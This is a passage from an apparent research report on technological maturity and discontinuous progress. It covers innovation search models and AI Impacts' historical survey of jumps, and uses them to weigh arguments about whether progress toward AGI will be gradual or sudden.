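Nuvolari compares macroinventions to new scientific paradigms, as Thomas Kuhn described them. A paradigm is a shared framework within which researchers agree on what the problems are and how to solve them. Murmann and Frenken (2006) similarly liken dominant designs to Kuhn's paradigms. By this analogy, a mature technology is one whose engineers mostly work within a single framework, whether or not a better one exists.

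Mokyr argues that microinventions respond strongly to prices and other economic conditions, whereas macroinventions usually come from lucky breakthroughs and respond only weakly to incentives. If he is right, heavy investment in a field makes steady improvements likely but does little to help predict when the next radical idea will come. The amount of past research would also be only weak evidence that no such idea remains.

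Nuvolari cites a study he did with two colleagues that confirmed the role of luck in the macroinventions of the Industrial Revolution. But industrial research laboratories appeared only later, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Organised research may since have made funding more effective at producing radical ideas, so the finding may not apply fully to a modern field with thousands of professional researchers.

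### Whether maturity can end

Most of these authors treat maturity as a phase that a new design can end. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the definition and measurement of technological discontinuities*, writes that after a discontinuity an industry often "de-matures" and looks more like a young one. Utterback thinks that stability makes established companies vulnerable, because they have organised everything around one product and cannot easily change. He expects a new wave of innovation to come from outside the industry or, in a few cases, from a revival of the old technology.

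An old technology can regain the lead from a newer one and still lose it later, as happened with computer monitors. In data from Sood and colleagues, cathode-ray tubes date from 1929, and liquid-crystal displays first overtook them in 1996. Cathode-ray tubes then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

"Mature" can describe a technology or an industry, and the difference matters here. Propeller airliners were still a mature technology after jets arrived, but aircraft manufacture became less settled. Similarly, deep learning could remain mature while AI as a field entered a new fluid phase. Premises 2 and 3 therefore have to be both about the technology or both about the industry.

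A mature phase can end, but that does not make it likely to end in any particular period. The DC-3's design had no major rival for nearly two decades, and incremental improvement of the light bulb lasted at least 46 years. Suppose, for illustration, that such phases last 30 years on average and have the same chance of ending each year. The chance that one ends in the next ten years would be a little over a quarter. On these assumptions, a forecaster should expect the phase to continue through those ten years, but not with great confidence.

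Performance doesn't necessarily jump even when a new design ends a mature phase. Inkjet printers performed worst in their market when they were introduced, and Sood and colleagues report that the printers became dominant through small but frequent improvements.

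## Why improvements might get smaller as a field matures

The historical evidence that improvements get smaller as a technology develops is weak, so premise 1 would be more convincing if there were also a reason to expect this. One possible reason is that good designs are harder to beat once engineers have tried many others. A product with many parts may also improve smoothly because no single part matters much. And when many people are looking for large gains, there may be few left for any one of them to find.

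### Invention as a series of draws

In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) tried to explain why a product tends to get cheaper as a factory makes more of it. He supposed that people try techniques at random from a fixed population of possible ones, and adopt a technique only if it beats the one they already use. Each trial is then a draw from a probability distribution, and the state of the technology is the best draw so far.

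In a model like this, the chance that the nth draw is a new record is 1/n. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) includes a short derivation. The second draw is equally likely to be better or worse than the first, so it sets a record half the time. The third is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three, so it sets a record a third of the time, and so on. The argument uses only how the draws rank against each other, so it works for any continuous distribution, as long as the draws are independent and the distribution stays the same.

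Records therefore quickly become rare. On average, the first 10 draws produce 2.9 records (counting the first draw as a record), the next 90 produce 2.3, and the 900 after that produce 2.3. To have an even chance of beating their best design so far, engineers have to try as many new designs as they have already tried.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) applies the same idea to the whole economy. Over three decades, the number of researchers in American industry grew dramatically, but the number of successful domestic patent applications showed little upward trend. This makes sense if a technique must be better than every existing one to be patentable, because a steady flow of patents then takes more and more research.

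Improvements can become rarer without becoming smaller. A field might set a new record only once a century and still make an enormous advance each time.

### How large the next record is

How much a new record improves on the old one depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly the probability of a draw falls as results get better. The size of the improvement differs greatly across three examples.

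Suppose first that every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and nothing above 1 is possible. After n draws, the average distance between the best so far and the limit is 1/(n + 1). The next record falls, on average, halfway into that gap, so the average improvement is 1/(2(n + 1)).

An exponential distribution has no upper limit, but very good draws are rare. If the average draw is 1, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). Wergen (2012) explains in *Records in stochastic processes* that this distribution is memoryless. The amount by which a new draw beats the record follows the original distribution, so the record always rises by an average of 1 when it is broken.

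Under a power law, very good draws are more common. If the exponent is 2 and the lowest possible quality is 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², so a quarter of draws exceed 2 and one in a hundred exceeds 10. The ratio of a new record to the old one follows the same rule, so a new record is on average twice the old one.

| Distribution of designs | Average next step after 10 draws | Average next step after 100 draws |
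|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Exponential with an average of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 |

So under random search, steps shrink in the first case, stay the same size in the second, and grow in the third. This result supports premise 1 most clearly when a technology is approaching a limit, which is only one of the signs of maturity.

Even near a limit, steps shrink only on average. With uniform draws, there is a 31% chance that a step is larger than the one before it. *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (2013) examines sequences in which every step is smaller than the last, and such sequences become less likely as the search goes on. One unusually large late step in a mature technology is therefore not strong evidence against the uniform model.

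A power law would also be hard to recognise from a short history. With an exponent of 2, half of all new records are less than 41% better than the old one, while one in a hundred is more than ten times as good. A field could easily make a dozen modest improvements in a row, and they would be weak evidence about the size of the next one.

Whether improvements get smaller also depends on how they are measured. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) considers a case in which engineers draw costs uniformly between 0 and 1 and look for the lowest. When they find a cheaper technique, it costs half as much as the current one on average, so the savings shrink in dollars but not as percentages. If someone records output per dollar instead, the same draws follow a power law with an exponent of 1, for which the average draw is infinite, and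 the steps can grow as the search continues.

### Evidence about the upper tail

Kortum thought the aggregate data pointed to a power law. Productivity had grown at a fairly steady percentage rate while the number of patents stayed flat. If a fixed share of improvements leads to patents, each patent must represent about the same percentage improvement as earlier ones. He showed that this requires a Pareto distribution, another name for a power law.

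*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) argues that a less extreme distribution could also produce steady growth. It treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. Each ingredient can be included or left out, so N ingredients give 2^N possible recipes: 10 give 1,024, and 20 give more than a million. Most recipes may be bad. But if the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best one improves exponentially, even if the distribution has a thin upper tail.

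In Kortum's theory, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year is enough because each is a large improvement, whereas in Jones's the number has to keep rising because each is small. Jones finds that the annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. Kortum was writing fairly soon after patenting began to rise. His later article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, reports that the number of patents was roughly constant for three decades before applications rose sharply from the mid-1980s.

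The newer data are only weak evidence that improvements are small. Patent numbers can rise because companies patent a larger share of their inventions, even if the inventions themselves haven't changed. Very large improvements can also be rare across an economy as a whole but less rare in some fields.

### What the steps are worth in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of past progress it represents. None of these economists or physicists converts steps into years, so the figures that follow come from simple arithmetic on their models and are not measurements of any real technology.

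In the exponential case, suppose a field has made the same number of draws every year since it began. After n draws, the next draw has about a 1/n chance of setting a record, and a record adds 1 on average, so progress per draw is about 1/n. An average record therefore adds as much as n draws at the recent pace, which is as many draws as the field has made so far. That is 10 years of progress in a 10-year-old field and 50 years in a 50-year-old field, although the record adds the same amount in both.

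AI Impacts also subtracts the time since the last record, which gets longer as a field ages. Even so, the chance that a new record comes at least ten years early rises from about 23% in the 10-year-old field to about 52% in the 50-year-old one.

The other two distributions behave similarly. At constant effort, an average step is worth as many years of progress as about half the field's age when the draws are uniform, and about twice its age when they follow the power law. Measured in years of progress, jumps therefore grow as the field ages even in the uniform case, where the steps themselves shrink, because the pace of progress falls faster than step size.

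These numbers use the field's recent pace. Using the average pace since the field began would give smaller numbers, because early progress was faster. With one exponential draw a year, an average step would then be worth 3.4 years of progress after a decade and 19 years after a century, so the jumps would still grow as the field ages, but more slowly.

Suppose instead that research effort keeps growing, so that the total number of draws doubles every year. The best draw from an exponential distribution then rises by about 0.69 a year, and an average step is worth about 1.4 years of progress, however old the field is. A step worth ten years would have to be about seven times the average, and roughly one step in a thousand is that large. If the total grows by only 10% a year, an average step is worth about 10.5 years.

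In this model, jumps stay small because effort is growing, not because there is a lot of it. Two fields of the same age, one that always had ten researchers and one that always had ten thousand, would have equally large jumps when measured in years. The larger field would make more draws each year, but it would also have a better record to beat. The amount of investment in AI therefore matters less here than whether it is still growing quickly when AGI arrives.

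### When the distribution itself changes

All of this assumes that engineers keep searching the same population of designs. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), Evenson and Kislev distinguished applied research, which searches a given distribution, from basic research, which shifts it.

A shift in the distribution from which designs are drawn can make late progress abrupt. Suppose 100 uniform draws between 0 and 1 have produced a best design of 0.99, and then a scientific discovery allows engineers to draw between 0 and 2. Their next draw has about an even chance of setting a record. If it does, the average improvement is about 0.5, which is a hundred times the average for a record drawn from the old distribution. A key innovation might have this effect, and engineers could not have predicted it from the earlier draws.

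But basic research can also move the distribution gradually. Wergen describes a model in which the average draw rises steadily, so records eventually occur at a constant rate instead of becoming ever rarer. For one standard distribution, if the average rises by 0.1 with each draw, about one draw in ten sets a record in the long run. An old field with a steady supply of new science could therefore keep improving without any large jumps.

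Which of these is more common depends on science, which most search models leave out. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises earlier models for omitting the exchange between science and technology. To keep his model simple, Kortum left out the effect of one researcher's discoveries on other people's research, though he did not think it unimportant.

Another unrealistic assumption is that each draw is independent of earlier ones. Researchers build on what they have already found. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated the evolution of logic circuits and found that complex designs did not emerge until designs of intermediate complexity existed. This is a reason to expect some gradual progress before a complex invention, but the intermediate designs may be much less useful than the final one.

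### Products with many parts

Improvements may also get smaller when a product has many parts. Suppose it has k parts that all cost the same. Halving the cost of one part reduces the total cost by 1/(2k), which is 25% for a product with two parts, 5% for one with ten, and 0.5% for one with a hundred.

Having many parts can make a technology's progress smoother without making it slower. Suppose engineers have a 10% chance each year of finding a way to halve the cost of any given part. A product with a single part gets 5% cheaper per year on average, but its cost usually stays the same for several years and then halves. A product with a hundred parts also gets about 5% cheaper per year on average, and in about three years out of four the fall is between 3.5% and 6.5%.

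This supports premise 1 only if products gain parts as they mature, or if their costs become more evenly spread across parts. That is plausible for aircraft, since a modern airliner has far more parts than the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but less obvious for light bulbs. The calculation also requires a measure that adds up across parts, as cost does. If a machine doesn't work until every part is good enough, fixing the last part may make it useful in one step.

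Parts also affect one another. A bigger battery makes a car heavier, which may mean changing the brakes. McNerney and colleagues built a model of such interactions in which each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

1. An engineer picks a part at random.
2. The engineer draws new costs for that part and for every part that depends on it.
3. If the combined cost of these parts falls, the engineer keeps the changes. Otherwise everything stays as it was.

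Interactions between parts make an improvement much less likely. If an independent part already costs a tenth of the maximum, a replacement with a cost drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If three such parts must be replaced together, the chance that their combined cost falls is about 0.45%. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the number of attempts eventually halves the cost of a product whose parts don't interact, but cuts it by only about 21% if changing any part affects three parts, including itself.

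Slower progress isn't always smoother. McNerney and colleagues found that how smoothly costs fall depends on how many parts are tied for hardest to improve. In one of their simulated seven-part designs, four parts were tied, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single part was much harder to improve than the rest. As the other parts became cheap, this one came to account for most of the total cost. Improvements to it were rare, but each caused a large drop in the total.

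Maturity made the second design's progress more erratic. When the product was new, the part that was hard to improve was only one expense among several, so improving it lowered the total cost less than it did later. The large drops in cost also became rarer with time, and someone who looked at the product during a long wait between them could easily have concluded that it had no large improvements left.

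There is some evidence that interactions between a technology's parts slow progress in real technologies. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) studied 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To estimate how strongly each technology's parts interact, Basnet and Magee searched its patents for six words that tend to appear when an inventor describes one part or function interfering with another. Technologies with fewer of these words in their patents improved faster, and the correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56.

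That correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates, which is respectable for such an indirect measure. But it concerns average speed, so it tests only half of the model. Basnet and Magee did not examine how large the steps were, or whether technologies with a single bottleneck improve more erratically.

The most important exception to averaging is a redesign that changes every part at once. Halving the cost of all hundred parts cuts the total by 50%, the same as if the product had only one part. McNerney and colleagues assume that the pattern of dependencies between parts never changes, but they acknowledge that real improvements often come from changing it. A new arrangement might remove a bottleneck or make the old parts unnecessary.

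Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has asked whether AI has enough separate parts for improvements in them to average out into smooth progress. He notes that neural networks are fairly uniform and not very complicated, so they offer few components to improve. Building and running them involves many more, including chips, optimised code, methods for spreading work across machines, and many settings that developers have to tune. If computing power remains the main constraint, steady improvement in these parts could produce steady improvement in AI. An idea that changed the network's basic design could still affect all of its abilities at once.

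### Why a crowded field might leave few large gains

Engineers tend to look for improvements where there is money, and Paul Christiano's argument for gradual progress starts from this. He regards it as a strong empirical regularity that valuable results usually take a lot of work. He also believes, a little less firmly, that larger potential returns attract more people. In his view, both make it rare for a small idea to have a large effect without much further effort.

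Somebody would probably have found a large gain already if it were easy to get. Many people will be working towards a gain that is hard to get, and they are likely to find smaller ones along the way. Christiano becomes more confident that doing much better in an area will take a lot of work when many people have searched it for longer. He expects progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grows.

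The Wright brothers fit this account, although their invention is a standard example of a jump. The first aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they were commercially important, and Christiano thinks this is closely related to why so few people were trying to build one. The brothers' success shows that two people can make a breakthrough in a field with very little funding, but it is weaker evidence about a field in which many companies are spending heavily on the same goal.

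Yudkowsky agrees that achieving something often takes a lot of work, but he thinks the argument for gradual progress needs further premises. Besides AGI being very expensive, it requires that several developers have already spent a smaller but still large amount and gotten a good share of the benefits. If spending $10 billion brings few of the benefits of spending $100 billion, even a well-funded field could advance suddenly. He adds that some achievements take 20 or 200 people rather than an entire industry, and that groups of core researchers often don't work well with more than about 50 people.

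His objection seems logically right, but Christiano can answer that companies rarely spend the larger sum until the smaller one has produced something. Investors who have seen no return on $10 billion are unlikely to provide another $90 billion. This is a good reason to expect useful intermediate products from an expensive project, but it doesn't apply to a breakthrough that turns out to be cheap.

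### Researchers who stop once they beat the record

Greenblatt suggests another reason progress in a crowded field can look smooth. Researchers often want to show that their method is the best so far. Once they have beaten the record, they have less reason to spend months finding out how much further the method could go.

His example is batch normalisation, a technique that standardises the signals passing through a neural network during training. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports results on ImageNet, the image-recognition test on which AlexNet had done so well three years earlier. A system gets five guesses per image, and its error rate is the share of images for which all five are wrong. A combination of six networks using batch normalisation lowered the record from 4.94% to 4.82%, removing only about one error in forty.

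Greenblatt thinks the technique is much more important than you would guess from that number, because removing it from later networks would greatly harm their performance even after retuning. He thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their system once it passed the record. If others then found the remaining gains one at a time, the gains from a single large idea would look like a series of small steps on a graph.

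This reading is plausible, but the example does not clearly prove it. The main aim of *Batch Normalization* was to make training faster, which a test of final accuracy would not fully reflect. Greenblatt himself thinks researchers go well past a record when it is easy, and cites ResNet, another image-recognition network, as a likely case.

If he is right, smoothly rising scores are weaker evidence for the maturity argument than they look, because the ideas behind them may have come in large, uneven steps. Developers close to AGI might also have less reason to stop just past their nearest rival if they expect a large reward for being far ahead. But small improvements by everyone else would still raise the level from which any jump began.

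### Secrets that a crowd can miss

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says the disagreement is partly about "secrets", meaning important information that few people, if any, know and that would give its owner an advantage. Christiano thinks valuable secrets are rare in large industries. Yudkowsky expects more of them, and is less confident that people find a secret sooner because it is valuable.

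Bensinger also objects to treating AI research as an efficient market, in which people quickly take up any profitable opportunity. Even in a perfectly efficient market, investors can act only on what somebody knows or has reason to suspect, so undiscovered facts can still surprise them. AGI could turn out to be relatively easy to build, even if the easiest way to build it is very hard to think of.

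He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Because of the physics, the first ones needed rare materials, many scientists and a huge industrial project. If the physics had been different, one person might have worked out how to build one, as Andrew Wiles did when he spent seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem mostly in secret. Either way, the power of the explosion would have depended on how nuclear reactions work, not on how many people had been trying to make better bombs.

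Crowding makes it less likely that an easy idea remains undiscovered. If researchers have a 5% chance of finding an idea each year, the chance that they still haven't found it after 50 years is about 8%. If the yearly chance is only 0.5%, that figure rises to 78%. A long search is therefore good evidence that a field has no easy breakthroughs left, but it does little to rule out ones that are hard to think of.

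The size of improvements also depends heavily on what researchers work on. If thousands of new researchers all refine the same design, they will try many variations of it and very few alternatives.

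## When the large jumps came in past technologies

AI Impacts' survey of 38 trends, from the spans of bridges to the energy of particle accelerators, is the largest collection of historical cases for checking whether large jumps tend to come early. AI Impacts found at least one jump worth ten years or more of earlier progress in 20 of the trends. Twelve trends had a robust jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. Ten events caused all of these century-long jumps, since a single event can advance several measures at once.

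In the average trend, about 14% of all progress came from large, robust jumps. Most trends had none, and in those with at least one, the share was 38%. The average chance of such a jump in a given year was only about 0.1%. The 14% can be so much higher because one jump can contain as much progress as centuries of ordinary work. The 0.1% is the better starting point for forecasting whether next year will bring a jump, and the 14% for whether a particular advance will come as part of one. Grace reads the 14% this way.

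Both numbers are probably too high for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for cases with jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a reward and by searching the web for images of graphs with abrupt changes, and then favoured those that seemed to show jumps and had usable data. It describes the result as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound, though it followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

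The selection may also distort the timing. People thinking of sudden advances will remember the first atomic bomb more readily than an unusually long bridge, so the survey may include too many jumps from new inventions and too few from old ones. Record-keeping also affects the timing, since most of the jumps came after 1800, when there is more data. But Grace found no obvious increase since then, and seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps had happened by 1960.

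Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Three trends came close to measuring the overall value of a technology, including its costs, and none jumped, though they were the hardest to measure. One possible explanation is that people put less effort into any single feature than into what they ultimately want. If so, heavy effort might make jumps rarer, which is a premise of the maturity argument. Grace lists this as an open question that the survey did not test.

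Grace also found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 trends. In 14 of them, a sharp change coincided with a jump, so at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp change of rate. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. Part of the association could come from the method, because a faster rate can look like a jump when measurements are far apart. If the association is real, people who see a jump should also expect faster progress after it.

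### Old activities and new kinds of device

AI Impacts did not record how old each technology was when it jumped. The table gives two ages for each of the ten events: how long people had been doing the task, and how long the kind of device that made the jump had existed. When an aeroplane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, people had been making the crossing for more than four centuries, but aeroplanes were only 16 years old. The ages and the choice of what counts as a kind of device are this report's own rough classification.

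| Event | Size of jump in years | Activity and its age | Kind of device and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | about 9,000 | Building tall structures, over 5,000 years | Pyramid, new |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | about 400 | Building ships, thousands of years | Ocean steamship, about 20 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Sending messages across the Atlantic, 366 years | Electric telegraph, about 20 years |
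| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Sending messages across the Atlantic, 374 years | Electric telegraph, about 30 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Sending objects upwards, since prehistory | Gun, about 600 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Crossing the Atlantic, 427 years | Aeroplane, 16 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | Building bridges, thousands of years | Suspension bridge, at least 500 years |
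| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | Making explosives, about 1,000 years | Nuclear weapon, new |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Carrying weapons across the Atlantic, 465 years | Large ballistic missile, 15 years |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | Finding warmer superconductors, 76 years | Copper-oxide superconductor, 1 year |

The Atlantic ages are counted from Columbus's first voyage in 1492. The age for tall structures is counted from the Tower of Jericho, which World Economic Forum (2019) places at the start of its timeline, in 8000 BC. The same timeline lists Djoser's pyramid as the start of Egypt's era of pyramids.

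All ten jumps came in activities at least 76 years old, and nine came in activities more than 350 years old. This is only weak evidence that old fields are prone to large jumps, because AI Impacts' method is more likely to identify large jumps in activities with long, slow trends. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, the record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13.

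But eight of the ten jumps came from kinds of device no more than about 30 years old, and three of those kinds were new or one year old. The other two jumps, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge, came from old kinds. So the typical large jump in this survey came from a young kind of device in an old activity.

The count of eight depends on debatable choices. The Great Eastern is the weakest case, since steam was fairly new at sea but ships were ancient, and other steamships of the time were much smaller. If it counts as a ship, seven of the ten jumps came from young kinds of technology. The two telegraph cables could also count as a single development. Almost any invention looks young if the kind of technology it belongs to is defined narrowly enough.

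A more serious limitation is that the table includes only advances that involved a jump. Many new kinds of technology arrived without one. Communication cables went from copper to optical fibre, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years between 1840 and 2015 in a combined measure of how much information people could send and how far. Penicillin caused no such jump in progress at reducing American deaths from syphilis. Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear of the barrel, seem to have fired no faster than some other guns of their time.

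The survey therefore gives some reason to think that large jumps usually come from young kinds of device, but this does not mean that a young kind will usually produce one. To compare young and old kinds, researchers would need to know how many records each set without a large jump. If young kinds set 80% of all records, they would account for about 80% of the large jumps even if each of their records were no more likely to be a large jump than any other record.

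### Two jumps from old kinds of device

The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span of about 3,500 feet, virtually double the largest earlier span, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*. By then, people had been building suspension bridges for at least 105 years, counting from the Menai Suspension Bridge of 1826. The data behind AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* include a much earlier one, the Chakzam Bridge of 1430.

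The bridge's chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a new theory, which implied that a longer deck needs less stiffening for its length because its own weight helps to hold it steady. His deck was several times thinner for its length than was normal. The bridge still worked on the same principle as earlier ones, with a deck hanging from cables, so it would be circular for someone defending premise 1 to call it a new kind of bridge only because its span was a large jump. A better defense is that the site may have been unusual. Grace notes that the bridge later became the busiest in the world for motor vehicles, so an exceptionally long span may have been worth more there than elsewhere.

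Bridge spans also allow a comparison within one kind of device. Since 1826, suspension bridges have produced seven jumps of more than ten years:

| Year | Bridge | Main span in feet | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | Menai | 577 | 146 |
| 1834 | Great Suspension Bridge | 889 | 403 |
| 1849 | Wheeling | 1,010 | 70 |
| 1869 | Niagara Clifton | 1,260 | 14 |
| 1931 | George Washington | 3,501 | 132 |
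| 1937 | Golden Gate | 4,200 | 19 |
| 1998 | Akashi Kaikyo | 6,532 | 56 |

The two largest jumps came first, which fits premise 1, but others followed. The Akashi Kaikyo Bridge was 56 years ahead of the trend, when modern suspension bridges were more than 170 years old. These sizes are rough because the history of bridge spans does not closely follow a line or an exponential curve. AI Impacts tried a few other trend lines. The 1834, 1869, 1931 and 1998 bridges were jumps under all of them, and the other three were jumps under some but not under all of them.

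The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, is a different sort of exception. Its shells rose to 42 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) compares it with a German naval gun of 1914 and estimates that it came 227 years ahead of the earlier trend. The paper may have missed some intermediate guns, but even if altitude had risen steadily over the four years between the two guns, each year would have brought more than fifty years' worth of extra progress.

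Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. It fired a small payload, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The German army accepted these flaws in return for range because it wanted to frighten Parisians more than to destroy Paris. If so, the jump came from a change in what people wanted. A mature technology could jump for the same reason, without any new idea, if its makers had left some quality unimproved because nobody would pay for it.

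### Aircraft

Aircraft are the standard illustration of premise 1, with abrupt steps at the start and modest ones now. Flight distances show the abrupt early steps. The Wright brothers' longest flight in December 1903 covered 852 feet. They flew about 2.75 miles in November 1904 and about 24 miles in October 1905, about 150 times their 1903 distance. By 1912 the record for a closed-course flight was over 600 miles.

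Even so, the 1905 flight was not a jump in AI Impacts' sense. It came about six years ahead of a straight line through the 1903 and 1904 flights. It was slightly behind an exponential trend, because the record had grown 17-fold in the previous year and grew only about ninefold in 1905.

Speed records fit premise 1 less well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and identifies one jump of more than ten years. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, made that jump in March 1956, when powered flight was 52 years old. According to The Engineer, a British magazine, it flew at 1,132 miles per hour, 37% above the previous record. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, so this gain of about 300 was 19 years ahead of the trend. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year.

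A defender of premise 1 can point out that jets were much younger than aeroplanes. The first jet flew in 1939, 17 years before the Delta 2's record. The jump also depends on the rules for official records, which cover only aircraft that take off under their own power. A rocket plane released from a bomber reached about 1,600 miles per hour in 1953. If that flight counted, the Delta 2 would not have set a record.

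Transatlantic speed fits the pattern that premise 1 predicts, at least for the first step. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the 1919 flight at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Later jumps by aeroplanes were much smaller. The Focke-Wulf Condor reached 174 knots in 1938, 19 years ahead of the previous trend, and the Lockheed Constellation reached 288 knots in 1945, 25 years ahead. Each was about 65% faster than the previous aircraft on this list. Aeroplanes were by then 35 and 42 years old, but these improvements were still large enough to count as jumps.

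Modern airliners improve far more slowly. Since about 1970, the fuel that new models burn per passenger-kilometre has fallen by very roughly 1% a year. That is tiny next to a ninefold increase in distance, but the contrast between early and late aircraft is less clear when progress is measured in years instead of percentages. If a new airliner burns 15% less fuel than the best existing model, it represents about 16 years of progress at 1% a year. If the existing model is two years old, the new one arrives 14 years ahead of the trend and counts as a jump. If the existing model is 15 years old, the new one is only about a year ahead. A small improvement in airliners could therefore count as a moderate jump if it came soon after the previous best model.

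### Superconductors

Superconductors are a stronger counterexample to the idea that old fields do not jump. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury, which superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* traces the record from there. The record reached 16 kelvin in 1941, in a jump of 14 years, and was still below 30 kelvin 45 years later.

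A Nobel Prize-winning theory from 1957 appeared to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. By the mid-1980s, the search for warmer superconductors showed several signs of maturity. It was more than 70 years old, progress was slow, and it seemed close to a physical limit.

In 1986 two physicists found superconductivity at 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, after giving up on the alloys that most people had studied. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 26 years, though not a robust one, because earlier progress had been uneven. The main surprise was that such a material superconducted at all. A year later a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin, which was the 140-year jump. Another reached 105 kelvin the same year, and by 1993 the record was above 130.

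Someone who applied premise 1 to the whole field in 1985 would have been badly wrong. The apparent limit would have made the mistake worse, because it did not hold for the new class of materials.

But the jump is consistent with premise 1 if the premise is about kinds of device. Copper-oxide superconductors had been discovered only a year before the 1987 jump, and the older alloys did not suddenly improve. The first copper-oxide material did not beat the old record by much, and a second discovery caused the large jump. The second came so soon after the first that a forecaster would have had only about a year's warning.

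### Balloons and skyscrapers

Some inventions seem to have caused their largest jumps early. Hot-air balloons that could carry people appeared in 1783, and within three and a half months the record altitude rose from 24 metres to 2,700. AI Impacts measures a jump equal to 1,032 years of progress at the previous rate in 1784, when balloons were about a year old and one reached 4,000 metres. It measures another of 1,693 years in 1803, when balloons were about twenty years old and one reached 7,280 metres.

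Neither jump is among the ten robust ones, because nobody knows how high earlier objects went. Debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280 may have risen about 2.5 kilometres, and ancient kites could have flown one or two kilometres up. There are also no known records between 1784 and 1803, so some of the second jump may have been gradual. AI Impacts calculates that if the gain had been spread evenly over that period, each year would still have brought roughly 85 extra years of progress.

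The balloon jumps disappear if the measure is the greatest height above sea level that a person has reached, which also counts mountaineers' climbs. On that measure, AI Impacts (2022) found only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight in 1961, which came 23 years early.

Skyscrapers also made their larger jumps early, measured in years ahead of trend, as premise 1 predicts. Barr's (2017) history of New York's skyline says that builders had broken the key technological barriers to height by 1890. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Singer Building (1908) 383 years ahead of trend and the Metropolitan Life Tower (1909) 320 years ahead. A century later, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai was 90 years ahead.

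The order is different in percentage terms. The Metropolitan Life Tower was only 14% taller than the Singer Building, while the Burj Khalifa was 63% taller than Taipei 101, the previous record holder. The early towers scored so highly because building heights had been growing very slowly before them. Their jumps also count only among buildings, which excludes structures without floors for people to use. The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was 300 metres tall, well above both New York towers. The first skyscraper to cause a jump among structures of all types was the Empire State Building in 1931, which was 19 years ahead of the earlier trend.

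### Fifty technologies from a list

The claim that large jumps are much more common than 5% rests on an informal count by Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, who tried to avoid the bias of a survey that starts with suspected jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced discontinuously. He thought 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big". They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors, and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

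Sempere's list is closer to a random sample than AI Impacts' survey is, but his judgments are looser. He did not require a measured trend, and he admits that someone with an interest in discontinuities might see too many of them. Of the eight technologies on his list that AI Impacts had also investigated, Sempere thought seven had plausibly had big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Some of his cases may also concern how widely people used a technology rather than how well it worked. For example, people can start burning much more petroleum without any sudden improvement in their ability to heat a home.

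Sempere also calculated how long each technology existed before its first big jump. He left out printing and counted from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The 11 waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years, with a mean of 88. Only one was shorter than 30 years, which at first sight suggests that big jumps usually come late.

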